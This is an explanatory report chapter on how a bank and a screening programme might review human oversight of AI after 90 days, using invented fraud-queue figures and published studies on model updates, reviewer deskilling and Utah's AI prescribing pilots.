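The oversight record for the invented fraud queue commits the bank to a full review 90 days after launch. The interval appears to be a management convention, since 90 days is about one business quarter and many firms already report quarterly. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade-press article, describes teams that sample AI decisions every week or hold a larger review every quarter, although AI systems do not necessarily change on those schedules. It adds that there is no "regulatory magic number" for how often to review.

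*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists how often to check a deployed system as an open question. The paper, written for NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 publications and is mainly about generative AI. Workshop participants also asked whether to check systems on set dates or in response to events.

The bank needs both a fixed review date and events that trigger an earlier review. The date stops managers from postponing the review indefinitely because nothing seems wrong. But if the supplier replaces the model or complaints jump in week three, the bank should review the system then instead of waiting until day 90.

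### What three months can show

In 90 days the invented queue handles 36,000 alerts, or held payments, which is enough to see whether overrides are rising or falling, whether the caseload matches the record, and roughly what share of seeded errors the analysts catch. Many payment disputes will also have arrived. The bank can study overrides and workload on day 90, but it should wait another two weeks before counting errors in the newest payments, because most frauds in the working fraud system described earlier came to light within about ten days.

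The invented screening programme has to wait far longer than 90 days for its most important result, the number of interval cancers. Suppose it screens 20,000 women in its first 90 days, and about 1.7 per 1,000 later have an interval cancer, as in the MASAI trial. That makes 34 interval cancers over two years. On day 90, the average woman had her mammogram only 45 days ago. If the cancers appeared at a steady rate, doctors would have diagnosed about two of them by then, too few to support any conclusion.

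By day 90, the programme knows how many women the radiologists recalled and, for most of them, whether they had cancer. It can also run the AI on archived mammograms from three years ago, for which the interval cancers are already known, and use some of those images as seeded cases.

### Eight checks

Someone outside fraud operations should lead the bank's review, because the head of fraud operations owns the system and would otherwise be judging their own work.

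| Check | Question | Data | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changes | Are the cases and the model still the ones the bank tested? | Model version, thresholds, number of alerts, fraud rate | A new version, or a lasting shift in the number of "block" recommendations |
| 2. AI errors by subgroup | Is the AI wrong more often about some customers? | Outcomes by type of customer and payment | A much higher error rate in a group large enough to judge |
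| 3. Overrides | Do reviewers still disagree with the AI? | Override rate by week, reviewer and kind of recommendation | A steady fall while the AI's error rate stays the same |
| 4. Samples | Do reviewers catch errors, and what does the system fail to flag? | Seeded, withheld and unflagged samples | Reviewers miss most seeded errors |
| 5. Time and caseload | Do reviewers have the time the record promised, and do they use it? | Cases per reviewer, time per case | Many decisions in under ten seconds |
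| 6. Complaints and appeals | Can people get a wrong decision reversed? | Number, result and delay | Long delays, or the same complaint again and again |
| 7. Interviews | What happens that the log does not record? | Private conversations with reviewers | Reviewers are afraid to override, or cannot remember doing it |
| 8. Power to stop | Did anyone use it, and should anyone have? | The record's grounds for stopping, compared with the log | The grounds arose and nobody acted |

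The review checks for changes first because they affect how to interpret the other results. If the model changed in week six, a fall in overrides might mean only that the new version makes fewer mistakes. A team that compares 20 subgroups should expect about one to look unusual by chance, so it should treat a single odd result as a reason to collect more cases.

Several of these checks depend on decisions made before launch. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted performance baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review when a system departs from them. Rao and colleagues note that true outcomes in live use often arrive late or never.

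Interviews are hard to replace. Workshop participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also found that how people interact with AI took up a larger share of the participants' discussion than of the publications, which they think could mean that researchers have neglected it. A useful interview question is specific, such as "When did you last doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway?"

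### When the software changes during the quarter

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, show why an update should be checked separately. They ran two versions of one product on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its top score to a larger share of the cancers found at screening, but to about the same share of interval cancers.

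Radiologists had found the screening cancers without the AI, but not the interval cancers. With the new version, 23 of the 200 interval cancers rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. So the update made the software agree more with the radiologists, but its top score was no better at picking out the cancers they had not found. The update would be more useful to a programme in which the AI replaces a radiologist than to one that uses it to catch what two radiologists miss.

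The new version also gave its top score to more of the radiologists' false alarms. The radiologists had recalled 3,071 women who turned out not to have cancer. The old version gave 774 of these examinations the top score, and the new one gave it to 963. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 moved up to the top score, but 11 moved down. Both radiologists had considered the image at least moderately suspicious in 3 of those 11 cases.

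None of this shows how radiologists would respond to the new scores, because those who read the mammograms had seen neither version's output. But it suggests an easy precaution for a bank or hospital, which is to run both versions on the same closed cases before switching and count how many results get better and how many get worse. The average can improve even if the AI gets worse on some cases that reviewers have learned to leave to it.

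### The invented fraud queue after 90 days

All the results in this example are invented. The bank kept the same model, and the AI was right about 90% of payments each month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | All 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Overrides | 360 (3%) | 240 (2%) | 120 (1%) | 720 (2%) |
| Largest share of the AI's errors that analysts could have caught | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
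| Seeded errors caught | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 18 of 120 |
| Analysts' accuracy before seeing the recommendation | 85% | 84% | 83% | 84% |

The last row comes from the 40 payments a day that analysts judged before seeing the recommendation. These first answers serve as the bank's withheld sample. (The bank also planted 60 test payments with correct recommendations.)

To compare analysts using the AI with the AI alone, the bank only had to check the 720 payments where an analyst overrode a recommendation, because the decisions were the same for all the others. It found out whether each of the 720 was fraudulent by phoning the customer or waiting for a fraud report. The analysts had been right 540 times and wrong 180 times, a net gain of 360 correct decisions out of 36,000, or one percentage point. People alone decided about 84% of payments correctly, the AI alone about 90%, and the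 two together about 91%.

The arrangement works by that measure. The pair does better than either the AI or the analysts alone, which many pairs in published experiments do not. A manager who saw only these three numbers would probably recommend continuing the arrangement.

However, the analysts caught only 18 of the 120 seeded errors, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22%. The bank had assumed in its oversight record that they would catch at least half. The seeded cases were not unusually hard, since the analysts' 540 correct overrides also amount to about 15% of the AI's roughly 3,600 live errors.

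Both results can be true because the AI is usually right. Analysts who miss 85% of its errors still raise the accuracy a little if they rarely overrule a correct recommendation. The analysts did worst on fraud. Over the 90 days, the AI recommended releasing 1,350 fraudulent payments. The analysts stopped 100 of those but released 30 others that the AI had recommended blocking, so 1,280 got through instead of 1,350. The bank could truthfully say that a person decides every held payment, but those decisions reduced the frauds getting through by only about 5%.

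The analysts' overrides saved the bank about $490 a day, which is probably less than two analysts cost. This figure uses the merchant's cost estimates from earlier and a value of $100 a payment.

### Why the analysts stopped disagreeing

The seeded results suggest that the override rate fell because the analysts were catching fewer of the AI's errors. Their catch rate fell from 10 in 40 to 2 in 40, which is unlikely to be chance. The first check rules out a better AI or easier cases as the cause, because the model, the fraud rate and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

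The total also doesn't show how much the two analysts differed. In the third month, each decided 6,000 payments, and one overrode 108 recommendations while the other overrode 12. Both were far below the expected range, and the second analyst had almost stopped disagreeing with the AI.

The share of decisions made in under ten seconds rose from 12% in the first month to 41% in the third. Lack of time does not explain this, because each analyst's caseload stayed at about 200 payments, as promised in the record, which left two minutes per payment.

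Analysts judged 3,600 payments before seeing the AI's recommendations, which were wrong for 360 of them. The analysts' first answers were right for 302 of those 360, but they kept the right answer for only 126 after seeing the recommendation. So they could judge most of these payments correctly on their own, but gave up more than half of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

In interviews, both analysts gave the same reason. They heard about the complaint when they blocked an honest customer's payment against the AI's advice, but nobody told them when they had accepted a wrong recommendation. After three months, overriding the AI felt riskier to them than following it.

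The other checks turned up smaller problems:

- **Subgroups.** The AI was wrong in 180 of its 300 recommendations to block payments by customers who had recently moved house, or 60%, compared with about 35% for everyone else. Staff handling complaints had noticed this in the first month but had no instructions to tell the model team.
- **Unflagged payments.** Analysts found 2 frauds in a sample of 4,500. This suggests that the system releases about 22 frauds a day without holding them, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 80.
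- **The power to stop.** The override rate had been below the record's 5% minimum since the second week, which was grounds for switching off the recommendations. Nobody acted, because the weekly figure went to a dashboard that the duty managers did not open.

### Continue, change, pause or stop

The bank had written down these thresholds before launch, also invented:

| Decision | Threshold |
|---|---|
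| Continue | Analysts with the AI do better than either alone, and catch at least 50% of seeded errors |
| Change | Analysts with the AI do at least as well as analysts alone, but miss one of the targets for continuing |
| Pause the recommendations | Analysts with the AI do worse than analysts alone, or the AI is wrong about more than 15% of payments |
| Stop the arrangement | After a change, analysts still catch fewer than 30% of seeded errors |

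The result is "change" because even the top of the confidence interval, 22%, is far below the 50% needed to continue. If the interval had included 50%, the bank would have needed to collect more seeded cases before deciding. The bank should not pause the recommendations, because without them the analysts are right about 84% of payments and would make about 28 more wrong decisions a day.

Without written thresholds, someone would probably argue at this point that 91% is good enough and that seeded errors are artificial. The bank may well accept 91%, but it should then stop describing its analysts as protection against the AI's errors, which was its stated reason for having them.

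The bank makes four changes:

1. It corrects the oversight record, which now states that analysts catch about 15% of the AI's errors.
2. Analysts judge 120 payments a day before seeing the recommendation, up from 40. At an extra 20 seconds each, the additional 80 take about 27 minutes. In the first 90 days, analysts caught 35% of the AI's errors when they judged first and about 13% when they did not.
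3. Every week, analysts see the AI's errors that they accepted as well as the complaints about payments they blocked.
4. An override rate outside the expected range now triggers a call to the head of fraud operations and a new seeded test within a week. The old rule would have switched off a system that was more accurate than the people replacing it.

The second change might bring the analysts above the 30% threshold for stopping without making them a reliable safeguard, because 35% is still well short of half. If they fall below 30% again, the bank would end the arrangement. It could then go back to having people decide alone, or let the AI decide some payments and tell customers so, which may bring legal duties about automated decisions.

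### Whether reviewers lose their skill

In this invented example, the analysts' accuracy before seeing the recommendation fell from 85% to 83%. With about 1,200 such payments a month, a two-point drop could easily be chance. But a real loss of skill would matter a great deal, because the bank relies on the analysts if the AI breaks down.

The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier is the best-known evidence that reviewers' unaided performance can drop within three months. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without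 AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues themselves raise many of the reasons to doubt this finding. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The drop was also larger at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, as one would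 expect if those rates were partly luck. All four centres introduced AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors without it to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

The colonoscopies done with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Yet the paper cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the doctors' own detection had declined and the AI made up for only part of the decline. If so, some of the benefit measured in earlier trials may have come from comparing AI with doctors whom AI had already made less careful. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

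Even if the effect is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average, and they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The researchers suggest that people who get used to a system's help become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who has stopped concentrating might recover after a few days without the AI, but one who has lost the skill would need practice.

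It is also unclear how much the missed growths matter. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the AI was introduced as before, but these were so rare that a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

Scientific American cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying on AI too much. Sánchez recommends directly measuring performance with and without AI. Few hospitals or banks could check whether the fear is justified unless they recorded how their staff performed before they introduced AI.

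The pilot before launch is therefore also useful as a baseline, because it showed that the invented bank's analysts were right about 85% of payments. The payments they now judge first give them practice and show whether their accuracy is falling. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for people who oversee AI agents, including rotating staff and setting aside work that preserves their skills.

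### Loosening oversight by number of patients

A review can also lead an organisation to reduce oversight. Utah has temporarily relaxed its licensing rules so that companies can test AI that prescribes medicine. Two pilot programmes there reduce oversight based on the number of patients rather than the number of days.

The more recent pilot began in October 2026 and involves Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors check the AI's recommendation before the prescription goes out for the first 100 patients and afterwards for about the next 500, and that oversight then becomes lighter. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) instead describes the second stage as covering the first 500 prescriptions.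 Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from launch, makes the company responsible for monitoring the system, and says the state is not endorsing it.

More detail is available about the earlier pilot, in which AI from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages. In the first, physicians review every renewal for 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. In the third, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with an analysis of escalated cases every quarter and a broader review every year.

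A reviewer makes the decision only in the first stage. From the second stage on, the AI decides, and the physician can at best correct its decision.

Counting patients has a clear advantage over counting days because 250 patients always provide the same amount of evidence, while a 90-day pilot might include anywhere from 20 patients to 20,000, depending on uptake. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. That limit falls to about 1.2% after 250 patients without a serious error, and to about 0.24% after 1,250.

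A patient count doesn't measure how much time has passed. Doctronic's renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days. If 250 people signed up in the first week, physicians' advance checks of renewals would end before any of those patients had finished the medicine, and a harmful side effect might not have appeared yet.

A count also doesn't measure results. The draft's description of the stages lists several benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no level the AI must reach before oversight loosens. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the physicians saw the AI's decision before forming their own. As other safeguards, the state receives monthly reports and can end the Doctronic agreement at any time. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want prescribing AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

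The invented bank could require all three conditions before it reduces the number of payments that analysts judge first: at least 60 days, at least 120 seeded errors, and a catch rate of at least 50%.

### What to repeat, and when

The bank and the screening programme can repeat most of the checks on a fixed schedule, but they should run a comparison for every new model version.

| When | Invented fraud queue | Invented screening programme |
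|---|---|---|
| Every week | Override rate by kind of recommendation, and the share of decisions made in under ten seconds | Recall rates for flagged and unflagged mammograms |
| 30 days after a change in the oversight | 60 new seeded errors | New seeded cases from the archive |
| Before every new model version | Old and new versions on the same closed payments | Old and new versions on archived mammograms with known interval cancers |
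| Every six months | Accuracy before seeing the recommendation, errors by subgroup, interviews | The same |
| Every year | Full review, plus a rehearsal of switching the AI off | The same |
| From 27 months after launch | Nothing further | Interval cancers |

Sixty seeded errors are enough for the first retest. If the analysts now catch half of them, the confidence interval will run from about 38% to 62%, well above the old rate of 15%. Sixty cases are too few to confirm a small improvement, such as from 15% to 20%, but an improvement that small would not change the decision.

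The rehearsal matters because an organisation may never have used its power to stop the system. A bank that switches off the recommendations for one quiet morning will find out whether the duty manager knows how to do it, how quickly a backlog forms, and how well the analysts manage without the system.

Interval cancers come last because the women screened in the first 90 days do not complete their two years of follow-up until 27 months after launch. Even then, 34 cancers would give only a rough estimate, with a margin of about a third either way. Including every woman screened in the first year would bring the total to about 140 and cut the margin to around a sixth, but the programme would have to wait three years for the result, and by then it will probably be using a different version of the software.
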